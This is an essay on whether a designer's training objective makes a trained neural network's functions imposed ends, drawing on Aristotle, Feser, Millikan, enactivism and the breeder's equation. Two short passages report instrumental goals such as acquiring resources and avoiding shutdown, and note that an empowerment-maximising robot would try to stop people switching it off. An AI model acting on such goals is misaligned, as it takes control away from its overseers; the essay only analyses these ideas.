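# Does a designer-chosen training objective make a machine's functions imposed ends?

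## Natural ends, imposed ends, and two ways of selecting

Hylomorphism is Aristotle's view that a material thing is matter organised by a form, which makes it the kind of thing it is. Hylomorphists distinguish two kinds of purpose. A natural end is what a thing tends towards because of its own form, as an acorn tends to become an oak. An imposed end is a purpose a thing has only because a maker or user gives it that purpose, as with a corkscrew. Thomists, who follow the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas and hold a version of hylomorphism, think that a computer's ends are also imposed.

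A neural network seems a harder case. It is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which nobody sets by hand. Instead, engineers train the network, using a procedure that gradually changes the parameters until the network's outputs score well on some measure. If part of the finished network tracks whether a noun is singular or plural, no engineer put that part there. One reply is that the engineers chose the measure, so the network's functions are indirectly their purposes. But breeders of plants and animals also choose a measure, and hylomorphists still count a dog as a natural thing with ends of its own. Whether the comparison helps depends on the details of Aristotle's distinction and of how training and breeding work.

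### Nature and art

In the *Physics*, Aristotle counts animals and their parts, plants, and the simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) among the things that exist by nature. Each has within itself a source of movement and rest, where movement includes growth, alteration and change of place. A bed or a coat has no such source insofar as it is a bed or a coat. A dropped bed falls because of the material it is made of, which would fall in any other shape too.

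The words "in so far as" matter because a source of change inside a thing is not enough to give the thing a nature. The source must belong to the thing in virtue of what the thing is. Aristotle's example is a doctor who cures himself. The source of the cure is inside the patient, but it does not belong to him as a patient, because the same man merely happens to be both doctor and patient. Likewise, a spring inside a clock is not enough to give the clock a nature.

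Aristotle also reports an argument from the earlier Greek thinker Antiphon. If a planted bed rotted and sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. Antiphon concluded that the wood is the real nature and the carpenter's arrangement of it is incidental. Aristotle accepts the observation but replies that man is born from man, so by the same test the human form is a nature, as well as human flesh. Breeding true is a sign of having a nature but isn't required, since Aristotle also counts fire and earth as natural, and they don't have offspring.

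Modern Thomists' most common example comes from the American philosopher Edward Feser. In *Nature versus art*, Feser (2011) compares a liana, the vine that Tarzan swings on, with a hammock that Tarzan ties from living lianas. The parts of the vine work together without anyone's help to take in water and nutrients and to grow. The vines in the hammock have no tendency to work together as a hammock. Left alone, they keep growing as lianas do, which gradually spoils the hammock, so Tarzan has to prune and rearrange them.

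In technical terms, the vine has a substantial form, which makes it one thing with powers and tendencies of its own. The hammock has only an accidental form, an arrangement added to things that already have natures. Growing is a natural end of the vine, while holding up a sleeper is an end imposed on the hammock.

In one of Feser's variations on the example, the vines are dead. They no longer disrupt the hammock by growing, but they still don't have the nature of a hammock. They have the nature of a kind of wood that is durable enough to be useful for hammocks and many other things. In another variation, living vines have grown into a hammock shape by chance. Nobody made this object, but it still isn't a natural substance, because the vines have no more tendency to function as a hammock than before.

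Feser's later essay *Substance, teleology, and intentionality* (2023) calls the leftover category an aggregate, meaning a collection of natural things that has neither a substantial form nor a purpose from a maker. Tarzan's abandoned hammock falls down, dries out and becomes a heap that happens to hold back water. The heap behaves like a dam, but it only appears to have that purpose, because nobody built it as a dam. So even if no engineer designed a part of a neural network, it does not follow that the part has a natural end, because it might be like the heap.

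The same essay explains how a hylomorphist would tell which category a thing falls into. A natural substance has an internal source of change, powers that are more than the sum of its parts' powers, and built-in ends. Feser takes these features to go together, with the ends following from the thing's form and showing in its activity. The powers of a hammock, by contrast, reduce to the powers of the vines plus Tarzan's intention to use them for lying on. Feser classes computers with the hammock. But his claim is about computers in general and does not distinguish the machine from a trained network running on it, so it tells us less about trained networks than it may seem to.

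A natural end requires no awareness. In *Aristotle's Revenge*, Feser gives the example of the phosphorus in a match head, which is directed at producing flame and heat but has no wish to produce them. He lists five levels of natural directedness, from a cause's simple tendency towards its usual effect, through processes such as the water cycle, to plants, animals and human thought. Natural ends are common at the lowest level, where the copper in a computer has some, as does the wood in a bed. The dispute is over whether a trained network, as a network, has any of its own.

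A thing can have a natural end without having a good of its own, meaning something that benefits the thing itself and not just its maker or user. Phosphorus, for example, has no interests for its flame to serve. Living things have both. In *Teleological Perspectives in Aristotle’s Biology*, Gelber describes how Aristotle explains the eyelids of birds of prey. These birds hunt from high up, so they need sharp sight. Aristotle thinks sharp sight requires moist eyes, which are easily injured, so the birds have lids to protect them. The explanation starts from the bird's way of life, and the eyelid helps to preserve it. This explanation involves no designer, and Gelber stresses that Aristotle's god is not one. Aristotle also doesn't insist that every feature has a purpose. He thinks an animal's eye colour need not be for anything, and that bile is a useless residue.

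Aristotle often compares nature with craft, but he also distinguishes them. In both, he says, heat and cold can harden or soften the material, but they don't explain why the result is a sword or a hand. The smith's art directs the making of the sword, and that art is a form that exists in the smith while he works. The form that directs the making of the hand is present in the growing animal, which got it from a parent that already had it. Scholars disagree about what makes growth directed when nobody intends anything. On one reading, an acorn's growth is for the sake of an oak because it realises a potential for an oak. On another, the goodness of the outcome must be part of the explanation. Gelber thinks the first reading may be more plausible than its critics allow.

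### How training changes a network

Training starts with random parameters, so the network's first outputs are worthless. The engineers supply examples with the correct answers, and a loss function, which is a formula that scores the errors: the worse the output, the higher the number. A computer then works out, for every parameter, the slope of the loss, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. All these slopes together make up the gradient. Each parameter takes a small step against its own slope:

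new w = w − learning rate × gradient

Here w is a parameter and the learning rate is a small number that the engineers set. The procedure, called gradient descent, repeats this step many times. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, writes the same rule as s → s − η∇L, where s is all the parameters together, η is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Usually each step uses only a random selection of the examples, which makes it faster but a little erratic.

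A toy network has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and two inputs, 1 and 2. Its output is w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 2. The correct answer is 10, and the loss is the square of the error. The parameters start at random values, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, so the output is 5, the error is −5 and the loss is 25. The slope for each parameter is twice the error times its input, which gives −10 for w₁ and −20 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.05, w₁ becomes 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 and w₂ becomes 1 + 1 = 2.

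| | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| After one step | 3.5 | 2 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| After two steps | 3.75 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 1.56 |

The steps get smaller as the slope flattens, and the parameters settle towards 4 and 3, which give exactly 10. If both had started at 0, they would have settled towards 2 and 4, which also give 10. Whoever set this exercise chose the correct answer, the squaring of the error and the learning rate, but nobody chose the values 4 and 3. A real network can have billions of parameters, so the gap between what people specify and what training arrives at is wider.

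Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, go through more than one round of training. In pretraining, the network reads existing text and learns to predict the next word or piece of a word. In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the network is given the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* up to "unhappy in its own", and its parameters shift to make "way" more probable. Fine-tuning trains the same network further for a narrower purpose, such as being useful in conversation. In reinforcement learning, the network produces outputs, each receives a numerical reward, and the parameters shift to make well-rewarded outputs more likely.

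The reward can come from a formula, but often it doesn't. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a batch of responses, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, on those ratings. The reward model then stands in for the human reviewers, as *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) explains. So "the engineers chose the objective" can mean that they wrote a formula, or that they collected ratings and let training turn those into a score. In the second case, the criterion is itself a trained network, with parameters that nobody wrote.

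### How breeding changes a population

Breeders have a formula too. The breeder's equation is

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is the difference between the average of the parents the breeder picks and the average of the whole population. The response, R, is how far the average moves in the next generation. The heritability, h², is the fraction of the parents' advantage that appears in their offspring.

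Macmillan's *Genetically Variable Traits Change in Response to Selection* gives an example of S. A dairy herd averages 80 litres of milk and the farmer breeds only from cows that average 120, so S is 40 litres. This doesn't guarantee that the next generation will give more milk. If the better cows gave more only because they had better feed, h² would be zero, and their daughters would average 80 litres on the same feed as the old herd.

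A long-running experiment on maize in Illinois provides the data for a complete calculation. According to LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection*, the maize had an average oil content of 4.78 per cent in 1897. The breeders chose 24 plants that averaged 5.2 per cent, and the offspring averaged 5.1. So S = 5.2 − 4.78 = 0.42, R = 5.1 − 4.78 = 0.32, and h² = 0.32 / 0.42, or about 0.76, which means the offspring inherited roughly three quarters of their parents' advantage. The breeders kept selecting for over a century, and the high-oil line went from 4.7 per cent in 1896 to 22.1 per cent in 2004, far outside the range of the original population.

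The equation is an approximation. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on quantitative genetics, it assumes a linear relation between the traits of parents and offspring, and it predicts one generation well but many generations much less well, because selection gradually changes the genetic variation it acts on. The chapter also explains why h² is usually below 1. What a plant or animal passes on is only part of the cause of the traits a breeder sees, such as oil content or a cow's yield, so exceptional parents tend to have less exceptional offspring.

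According to the equation, the result also depends on both the breeder's choices and the heritability. The breeder sets S by picking parents, but wanting more oil does not raise the heritability, which depends on the plants and the field they grow in.

### Keeping some variants, adjusting one model

A breeder chooses among many individuals that already differ, keeps some of them out of the next generation, and has to wait for mutation and the reshuffling of genes to produce anything new. In gradient descent there is only one model, with no rival versions to reject. The gradient is a calculation of how the score would change if the model were slightly different, and the model is then adjusted in the direction that improves the score.

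Goldstein and Levinstein call training a form of artificial selection. They think it differs crucially from natural selection because mutations are random, while training adjusts a model's weights towards lower loss. They don't think this difference affects their own argument, which requires only a process that fixes what counts as success. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) similarly describes gradient descent as a strong, highly directed kind of selection acting on patterns of weights.

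Arthur goes further and argues that selection doesn't require a population. He imagines a lock with 23 letter wheels and a target phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take around 10²⁵ years to hit the phrase, but leaving each wheel alone once it shows the right letter cuts this to about ten minutes. There is only one lock, and nothing reproduces. On his account, the second method works because the wheels vary at random, some states last longer than others, and each state keeps most of the previous one. He thinks a network in training meets these conditions, since bad parameter values produce steep slopes and change quickly, while good ones barely change.

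The word "random" is the weak point. Picking examples at random makes the steps vary, but the gradient sets their overall direction. Arthur admits this but replies that counting biased searches as selection does little harm, citing selective breeding as a biological precedent. The precedent fits only loosely because, although a breeder influences which variants appear by choosing which organisms mate, mutations arise independently of the breeder's goals.

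A better defence of the comparison comes from mathematics. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied a method that mutates a network's weights at random and makes each mutation's survival depend on the loss. They proved that when the mutations are small, this is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise, and that the average over many runs is equivalent to plain gradient descent. In simulations, the match also appeared with mutations of ordinary size. The result covers mutation but not the crossing of two parents, so it doesn't apply directly to maize breeding. Still, it makes it hard to argue that blind variation and directed adjustment differ in kind, at least in the path the parameters take.

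The resemblance runs the other way as well. LibreTexts shows that, for a trait with a normal distribution, the breeder's equation can take the form

R = (V_A / W) × slope of W

where W is the population's average fitness, V_A is the heritable variation in the trait, and the slope is how fast W rises as the average trait value rises. Under artificial selection, fitness is mostly a matter of whether the breeder keeps you. So a population under selection also moves along a slope, uphill in fitness where a network goes downhill in loss, and V_A / W sits where the learning rate sits in the other formula. The engineer types the learning rate in. The breeder has to take the heritable variation that the population has.

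The remaining difference between breeding and training is that a plant has to live and set seed before a breeder can use it, so the breeder is never the only source of selection. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* mentions that natural selection can oppose strong selection for an extreme trait if the most extreme individuals are also less fertile. Parameters don't reproduce, and they change only through the loss and whatever else the engineers build into the training procedure.

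When Tarzan makes a hammock, he decides where each vine goes. Breeders and engineers control their results less directly. The Illinois breeders decided which plants to keep but did not design the chemistry that puts oil in a kernel, and engineers decide on a loss function but do not pick the parameters. In both cases, though, a person chose the criterion for a reason. Are the ends of the oily maize plant or the trained network therefore only that person's ends?

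## The view that the engineers' purpose passes down through the loss

One answer is yes. An ordinary artefact's functions are imposed ends because a person arranged its parts for a purpose, and Flynn (2026), in *Can AI Become Just Like Man?*, gives the same reason for AI. He argues that an AI system has only the unity that people impose on it, and that its functions come from its components working "in the arrangement we designed". But nobody designed the arrangement of the parameters in a trained network, so Flynn's conclusion needs a reason that also covers arrangements produced by training.

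Engineers do choose the loss, so the argument can start there:

1. Engineers choose the loss function for ends of their own.
2. Training keeps what lowers the loss.
3. So a trained part of the network is there to lower the loss.
4. If a thing has its purpose because a chooser's purpose picked it out, it has that purpose from outside.
5. So the functions of trained parts are imposed ends.

According to premise 4, the transmission principle, a chooser's purpose passes to whatever the chosen criterion selects, so the result has only imposed ends. No Thomist appears to have published the whole argument. The numbered version is reconstructed from claims that different writers make separately, and most of them leave the transmission principle unstated.

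### The case for the argument

Part of a language model tracks whether a noun is singular or plural. The engineers wanted good predictions of the next word, so they chose a loss that falls as predictions improve. After "the keys", a model that registers the plural will give "are" a higher probability than "is". This lowers the loss, so training strengthened the part that tracks number. The purpose of that part is to improve predictions, which is what the engineers wanted.

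The engineers' wishes also help justify the step from "there because it lowers the loss" to "there to lower the loss". Feser's heap of fallen vines holds back water, but it isn't there to do so, because nobody wants it to. The trained part has an effect that somebody wanted, and training kept it for that effect.

On this view, a trained network's functions come from the engineers' purpose, even though the engineers don't pick the parameters and often don't know what they do. The same holds in simpler cases. Suppose an inventor wants a stronger glue for chairs. Every day she makes a small random change to the recipe and keeps the change if the chairs hold better. After a year the recipe includes chalk. She never planned on chalk and has no idea how it helps, but it is there to make the glue hold, and holding chairs together is her purpose, not the glue's.

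The glue example is convincing partly because we assume that glue is a mere mixture, with no nature beyond those of its ingredients. If a year of testing had produced something with a nature of its own, the inventor's purpose would still explain why she kept it, but it wouldn't obviously follow that the thing had no other ends. The example therefore supports a weak version of the transmission principle, on which selection for a purpose gives a thing at least one imposed end. Ruling out natural ends in a trained network requires the strong version, in which the word "only" excludes ends of any other kind.

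The claim that training keeps what lowers the loss is also slightly too simple. The toy network with two parameters could settle on different values depending on where it started. Either result brings the loss to zero, so the difference between them comes from the starting values and doesn't affect the loss. The argument doesn't cover such differences, but this isn't a problem for its defenders, because a difference that does nothing is hardly a natural end either.

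### What Thomists and other Aristotelians have published

Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, comes closest to stating the transmission principle. His example is a text-correction program that starts to pick up words missing from its dictionary, or patterns in irregular verbs. He grants that these new dispositions might be a rudimentary form of Aristotelian teleology, but replies that they "derive from and depend on" the extrinsic teleology that engineers introduced. So he thinks the engineers' purposes reach even the abilities that a system develops through learning. He doesn't mention loss functions or explain how the purposes reach these abilities, so the premises about training have to supply that explanation.

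However, an end may derive from someone's purpose without being imposed, and Thomists have a particular reason to say so. Tabaczek quotes Aquinas's view that all things flow from God's will, and Aquinas compares natural things to an arrow that an archer aims, yet both hold that natural things have ends of their own. A Thomist therefore has to explain why ends that come from an engineer's will are imposed when ends that come from God's will can be natural. One explanation is that God gives things their natures, while engineers only rearrange things that already have natures. On that explanation, whether a machine's ends are imposed depends on whether training does more than rearrange, rather than on who chose the criterion.

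Tabaczek also argues that AI systems are sophisticated aggregates of parts, so any goal-directedness they have is accidental. If he is right about this, he doesn't need the transmission principle, because an aggregate has no natural ends as a whole, whether or not anyone chose how it came about.

He also classes AI's goal-directedness as teleonomy, a biologists' term for goal-directed behaviour that results from a program. Nahas (2025) explains in *Organisms as Agents* that the biologist Ernst Mayr applied the term to organisms because he thought they followed a genetic program that natural selection had produced. If animals and computers both run on programs in this sense, the term doesn't distinguish them, and the difference must lie in Tabaczek's further claim that the AI's program comes from outside.

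*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) takes an Aristotelian but not a Thomist approach to what kind of thing an instrumental goal is. An instrumental goal is a sub-goal, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, that helps with many different final goals. Fourie starts from the claim that AI systems are complex artefacts. On his account, people impose ends on them "through training, deployment and institutional contexts". These ends are extrinsic in the same way as a bed's, because serving users is not part of the nature of silicon, just as holding up a sleeper is not part of the nature of wood.

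Fourie then explains how an artefact can do things that its makers never planned. He uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which means that something is necessary if a given end is to be achieved. A house requires bricks and beams, for example, and a bed must be stable and roughly horizontal. Similarly, if training rewards long-range planning and a company then runs the system where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary for the imposed end, even though nobody made it a goal.

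Fourie writes about behaviour, but the idea extends naturally to the inner parts of a network. If the end is to predict the next word of English text accurately, some part of the network has to track whether the subject is singular or plural, because English verbs agree with their subjects. This is true even if the engineers never thought about grammar. It is probably the best way to explain how a general purpose could account for a very specific part.

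Hypothetical necessity doesn't show where the purpose comes from, though, because, as Fourie says, it works the same way for natural ends. Aristotle's account of the eyelids of birds of prey has this structure. Fourie calls the network's ends imposed because the network is an artefact, which he assumes from the start and doesn't derive from the choice of a loss. So he states the conclusion of the numbered argument and counts training among the ways people impose ends, but he doesn't argue from the transmission principle.

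His account also raises two complications for the view that the engineers' purpose passes down through the loss. He points out that the training objective may differ from the institution's objective and from what users want, so there may be several conflicting purposes and no single one to pass down. He also thinks that some of what AI systems do is accidental, as in Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, training data, a user's request and an infrastructure limit can combine to produce behaviour that nobody aimed at and that no imposed end required.

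Another argument for this conclusion relies on the idea of a tool. Scholastic philosophers, who developed Aristotle's ideas in the medieval universities and afterwards, distinguish a principal cause, such as a sculptor, from an instrumental cause, such as the sculptor's chisel. Davison (2024), in *Tools are for the worker*, applies this distinction to machine learning. Following Aquinas and later Thomists, he defines an instrument as something that acts only because an agent moves it, so human makers and users are primary. In Christ Church, Oxford's interview *AI meets theology*, he says it is truer that the sculptor carves the statue than that the chisel does, but adds that Aquinas recognised a sense in which the chisel produces what the sculptor makes.

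Davison treats machine learning as something that people act with. To support the transmission principle, this view needs a further step, reconstructed here, in which the training procedure is like a sculptor's chisel and the trained network is like the statue. The analogy would explain how a purpose can pass through a process that has no purposes of its own, since a statue has its sculptor's purpose even though the chisel has none.

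The comparison is inexact because a sculptor usually has the statue's shape in mind and guides each blow, as Aristotle's smith has the form of the sword in mind. No engineer had the form of the number-tracking part in mind. Defenders can answer that the inventor had no chalk in mind either, and the chalk still served her purpose. A more serious difficulty is that an instrument can also have natural ends. A horse's digestion still serves the horse when a rider uses it to get to town.

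Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, replies to four academics who argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. He argues that engineers design AI to simulate intelligence by means that require none, and that this is as true of machine learning as it was of earlier programs. He compares AI to stage magic, where the tricks remain tricks however good they become, because the performers use sleight of hand and illusions.

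This claim is about intelligence, not ends. Feser thinks that a vine, which has no intelligence, has natural ends. The essay supports the premise that engineers choose their training methods for ends of their own, and it shows that he thinks his objection to AI still applies when systems learn instead of following written rules. But it gives little support to the transmission principle, because his case rests on the method as well as the designers' intention. He thinks the algorithms respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meanings. The intention alone would not be enough, since a performer who meant to fake magic would still have produced real magic if sleight of hand could somehow do that.

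### Allies without Aristotelian forms

Enactivists, the cognitive scientists and philosophers who explain the mind in terms of how living bodies maintain themselves and act in the world, reach a similar conclusion without hylomorphism. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke 2009) describes robots whose engineers often leave the fine-tuning to evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm varies the robot's control system and keeps the variants that score best on a fitness function, a formula for how well the robot does, so the engineer doesn't have to work out which features of the surroundings matter for the task. Froese and Ziemke think robots of this general kind are more robust and flexible than older AI, but they deny that the robots' goals are their own.

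Froese and Ziemke's simplest example is a thermostat. An observer can describe it as aiming at a temperature, but the aim is the designer's. They argue that adding more machinery of the same kind doesn't change this. One researcher gave a robot two extra inputs that were supposed to represent hunger and thirst. Froese and Ziemke accept that the inputs affected what the robot did, but they think such additions only complicate the route from sensors to motors, and that the inputs count as hunger and thirst only for an outside observer. By the same reasoning, a fitness function that a designer writes changes the route from sensors to motors, but the score matters to the designer and not to the robot.

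Following the philosopher Hans Jonas, they say that an organism has something at stake because it has to keep working to exist, while a machine exists whether or not it is running. They think this stake, rather than freedom from a designer, is what machines lack. They admit that their view of meaning doesn't follow from this by logical necessity, and they ask readers to judge it by how well it fits a wider theory. If they are right, a robot that came together by accident would lack goals of its own just as much as an engineered one. Their argument therefore supports the conclusion about trained machines without relying on the transmission principle.

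Some enactivists see a use for selection under a designer's fitness function. Froese and Di Paolo think that evolutionary robotics could help to generate models of systems that produce and maintain their own identity, although they conclude that their own model doesn't meet all the requirements. The concession is limited, since a model of such a system need not be one itself. Still, it would be odd to pursue this project while believing that a designer's fitness function ruled out the result from the start.

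Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, puts more weight on where the goals come from. He writes that an algorithm's goals are "always imposed from outside". He thinks machine learning makes this easy to miss because it sets objectives indirectly, through huge datasets and broad training tasks. People still give a language model its task, even if it is as general as finding patterns in text to complete phrases. This comes close to the premises about engineers and training, and includes the claim that indirectness makes no difference. But Jaeger is talking about the whole model, not the functions of its trained parts. His deeper reason is also about organisms, which manufacture themselves and stay alive without anyone telling them to.

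Nahas offers another way to trace functions back to people. He argues that every goal must belong to some agent, and that things have functions by contributing to an agent's goals. A knife gets its function from its maker or user. Nahas writes about organisms, but his account suggests a similar argument about networks. If the number-tracking part has a function, it must contribute to some agent's goal, and if the network isn't an agent, that agent must be one of its makers or users. This argument doesn't need to explain how a purpose passes through a loss function. But it assumes that the network isn't an agent, which someone who credits it with natural ends might well dispute.

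### Goals that depend on the machine

Some AI researchers accept the complaint about outside goals and try to meet it. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a goal that depends on the machine's own body and surroundings and not on any particular task. They call it empowerment, and it measures how much the machine's actions could affect what it senses next:

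E = max I(S′; A)

Here A is the action, S′ is what the sensors register afterwards, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits the sensor reading carries about the action. The maximum is over all probability distributions over the actions. Suppose a robot can step in four directions and can always tell where it has ended up. In the middle of a room, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the steps fail and leave it in the same place, so only three results are distinguishable and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If someone switches the robot off, its empowerment is zero. Guckelsberger and Salge note that a robot that maintained its empowerment would therefore try to stop people from switching it off.

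Staying switched on looks more like the robot's own goal than winning looks like a chess program's. But somebody still decided to build a robot that maximises empowerment, so if the transmission principle is true, that goal is as much an imposed end for the robot as winning is for a chess program. Enactivists worry instead that maximising empowerment does not by itself give a robot the precarious existence of a living thing, and Guckelsberger and Salge partly concede this.

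*Subjective functions* (2025) proposes agents that create new goals. Each agent would decide which goals to pursue using a higher-order objective defined by its own features, not by an outside task. A defender of the transmission principle would reply that a person wrote that objective too. Other researchers have built systems that reward themselves for learning to predict or control their surroundings, or that construct new objectives from experience. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes these methods as a move towards standards of success that are less fixed in advance, but concludes that nobody has yet achieved full autonomy in the enactivist sense.

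This reply risks implying that people have no goals of their own, because it counts an agent's goals as its own only when the agent also set the criterion behind them. People invent new goals all the time, but nobody chose the basic dispositions they had as infants. A defender can answer that natural selection isn't a chooser and has no purpose to pass on. That protects human goals, but it makes everything depend on whether someone chose the criterion. Keeping what works yields only imposed ends when a person sets the criterion, and the principle doesn't settle the matter when nobody does.

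## The view that selection creates functions, whoever sets the criterion

Selected-effects theories, which are mainstream in the philosophy of biology, do not give a chooser this special role. According to them, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection kept the trait. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping helped earlier animals survive and breed, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect.

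If the same reasoning applies to training, the part of a language model that tracks singular and plural nouns has a function because tracking them lowered the loss. The engineers' wishes explain why they used that loss, but the function comes from the selection. However, the philosophers who developed the theory disagree about which kinds of selection count, which matters for both breeding and training.

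### Which kinds of selection count

The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed an influential early version of this view in 1973. On his account, Z is the function of X if X is there because it does Z and Z results from X's being there. A corkscrew has a spiral because spirals grip corks, and an animal has a heart because hearts pump blood. Wright meant the formula to cover both conscious choice and natural selection, so X can have a function whether or not anyone set the criterion.

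The formula counts too many effects as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats a counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse. A hose leaks gas that poisons anyone who tries to repair it, so the leak persists because of this effect, but poisoning people isn't the leak's function. Later theories therefore require a more specific history.

Karen Neander defines an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for the organ. This definition excludes the leak. Read literally, it also excludes any effect that only a breeder favoured, and everything in a neural network. But Neander was defining the functions of organisms' parts, so her definition doesn't show that other kinds of selection create no functions.

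Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016) drops the requirement that anything reproduce. On this definition, a trait's function is the activity that helped its bearer to reproduce more than others in a population, or to last longer than they did. For example, connections between brain cells don't reproduce, but if the brain keeps some and loses others because of what they do, the ones it keeps have functions. This definition fits training better than Neander's, because parameters don't reproduce, but good values tend to last.

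The theory still requires a population, but a network in training is a single model. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect each other's chances of lasting or reproducing. Pebbles on a beach mostly don't form a population in this sense. Hard pebbles outlast soft ones, but a pebble's chances of lasting depend little on how hard its neighbours are, so hardness has no function.

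Parameters fit Garson's theory better, because whether one parameter's value lasts depends on the values of the others. In the toy network with two parameters, w₁ rose from 3 because the output was too low. If w₂ had started at 3.5 instead of 1, the output would have been exactly 10 and w₁ would have stayed at 3. The fit is still loose, because what lasts is a value and not an individual, and Garson developed the theory for biology.

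Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who argues that natural selection and learning from feedback are two ways for a feature to persist because of its effects, and that both create functions. Butlin applies this to machines because training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the others. It doesn't seem to matter here who supplies the feedback. But Butlin also points out that every real form of learning comes from natural selection or from a designer, so the learning process has a function too. He thinks this should make us more confident that its products have functions. It also makes the designer relevant again, as the source of the machine's learning process.

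### Direct and derived functions

A theory by the American philosopher Ruth Millikan has a place for this earlier step. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, restates a definition from her book of 1984. Roughly, a thing can get a function F in either of two ways:

- It is a reproduction, such as a copy, of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did F. This is a direct function.
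- It is the product of a device that has the function of bringing about F, and that normally does so by producing things like it. This is a derived function.

A heart has the direct function of pumping. An octopus's skin pattern can have a derived function. Suppose an octopus settles on an unusual patch of rock and its skin takes on a pattern no octopus has ever shown. Selection can't have favoured that pattern, because it is new. But the system that changes the skin's colour has the function of hiding the octopus by producing patterns that match the background, so the new pattern has the derived function of hiding it.

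Millikan's definition also covers artefacts. She thinks human intentions have functions that match what people intend. If an inventor intends to make something that opens cans, the result has the derived function of opening cans, even if it uses a new principle and doesn't work. If it does work and a factory copies it for that reason, the copies also have the direct function of opening cans.

Millikan defines functions by history mainly to account for things that fail to perform their functions. A broken can opener can't open cans and a diseased heart may be unable to pump, but these are still their functions. This is hard to explain using only what the things can do now. The drawback of the definition is that an exact double of a person, formed by a chance collision of molecules, would have a heart with no function. Millikan accepts this and compares the double to fool's gold, which has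 enough of the signs of gold to mislead people.

Derived functions are the nearest secular counterpart of the transmission principle. Engineers build a training procedure to get good predictions, and the procedure normally achieves this by producing networks with useful parts. The number-tracking part is one such part, so it has the derived function of improving predictions.

However, this supports only the weak version of the principle, which doesn't rule out other ends. A thing can have both a derived function and a direct one, as the factory's can openers do. A derived function also isn't necessarily imposed. The octopus's pattern gets its function from the system that produced it, but that function serves the octopus.

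Millikan also treats the functions of organs, words and tools as a single phenomenon, and explains human intentions by the same kind of history. Her theory has no basic division between purposes that come from minds and purposes that don't. A Thomist who used derived functions to defend the transmission principle would have to find another basis for that division.

Whether the number-tracking part also has a direct function depends on what counts as a reproduction. Training changes the part slightly at each step rather than copying it. Later, a company may put the finished network on thousands of machines because it works well. The parts in those machines are copies, and they exist partly because the original part did something useful. So they seem to meet the condition for direct functions, even if the original didn't. It is odd that copying a file makes this difference, but no odder than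 the can opener case.

### Training, present use and whose purpose counts

Goldstein and Levinstein apply a selected-effects account to the weights of a language model. They hold that the function of a particular configuration of weights depends on its role in lowering the loss during training. They ask whether language models represent the world, and on some theories of representation the answer depends on functions. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving things. On such a theory, the states represent those things because responding to them helped earlier toads catch flies.

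Critics object that engineers train language models to predict words, not to represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting words. A model that has to predict the text of a physics textbook will do better if it has some internal grasp of physics. Training for prediction would then also select for keeping track of the physical world, even though the loss measures only prediction.

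Researchers can test what an internal part of a model does. In Goldstein and Levinstein's example, a model given the prompt "I ate these" should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". Researchers can change the model's internal representation of "these" from plural to singular and check whether "apple" becomes more probable. This reveals an effect the representation has now, but a selected function also depends on why training kept the representation.

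In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko shows that what a system does can easily differ from what it was selected to do. Imagine a scientist who has never seen a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat and uses a radiator to model how. The model won't show that the heat comes from a mechanism for producing light. Similarly, people can play chess, but evolution didn't adapt brains for it. Elber-Dorozko criticizes the habit of explaining the brain by comparing it with trained networks, but the warning applies to the networks too. Some of what they can do is probably a by-product of training for something else.

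A more basic objection is that training history may not determine a system's functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference abstract from 2026, proposes "deployment functions" instead. A system's deployment function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A part's deployment function is whatever it does that contributes to this. If a company uses a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even though most of its training was in predicting text.

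The abstract answers Hurshman's argument that engineers' intentions can't give functions to the parts of an opaque network because the engineers lack the necessary beliefs about those parts. Its example is Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Certain minerals in the concrete form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so forming the plates was the minerals' function. This case resembles the inventor's chalk in the glue, except that the minerals need no history of testing. They only have to contribute to what people use the concrete for.

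The case for deployment functions is partly practical. Researchers who study the insides of networks usually want to predict failures and make the systems more useful, so they care about the job a network does now. The proposal also allows for malfunction, since a part can fail to make its usual contribution.

On the other hand, a deployment function needn't explain why a part exists. Suppose that training on old web pages left a network with a part that recognises their layout, and a bank now uses the network to answer customers. If the part contributes nothing to that job, it has no deployment function, but training still explains why it is there. Both accounts can be right if they explain different things.

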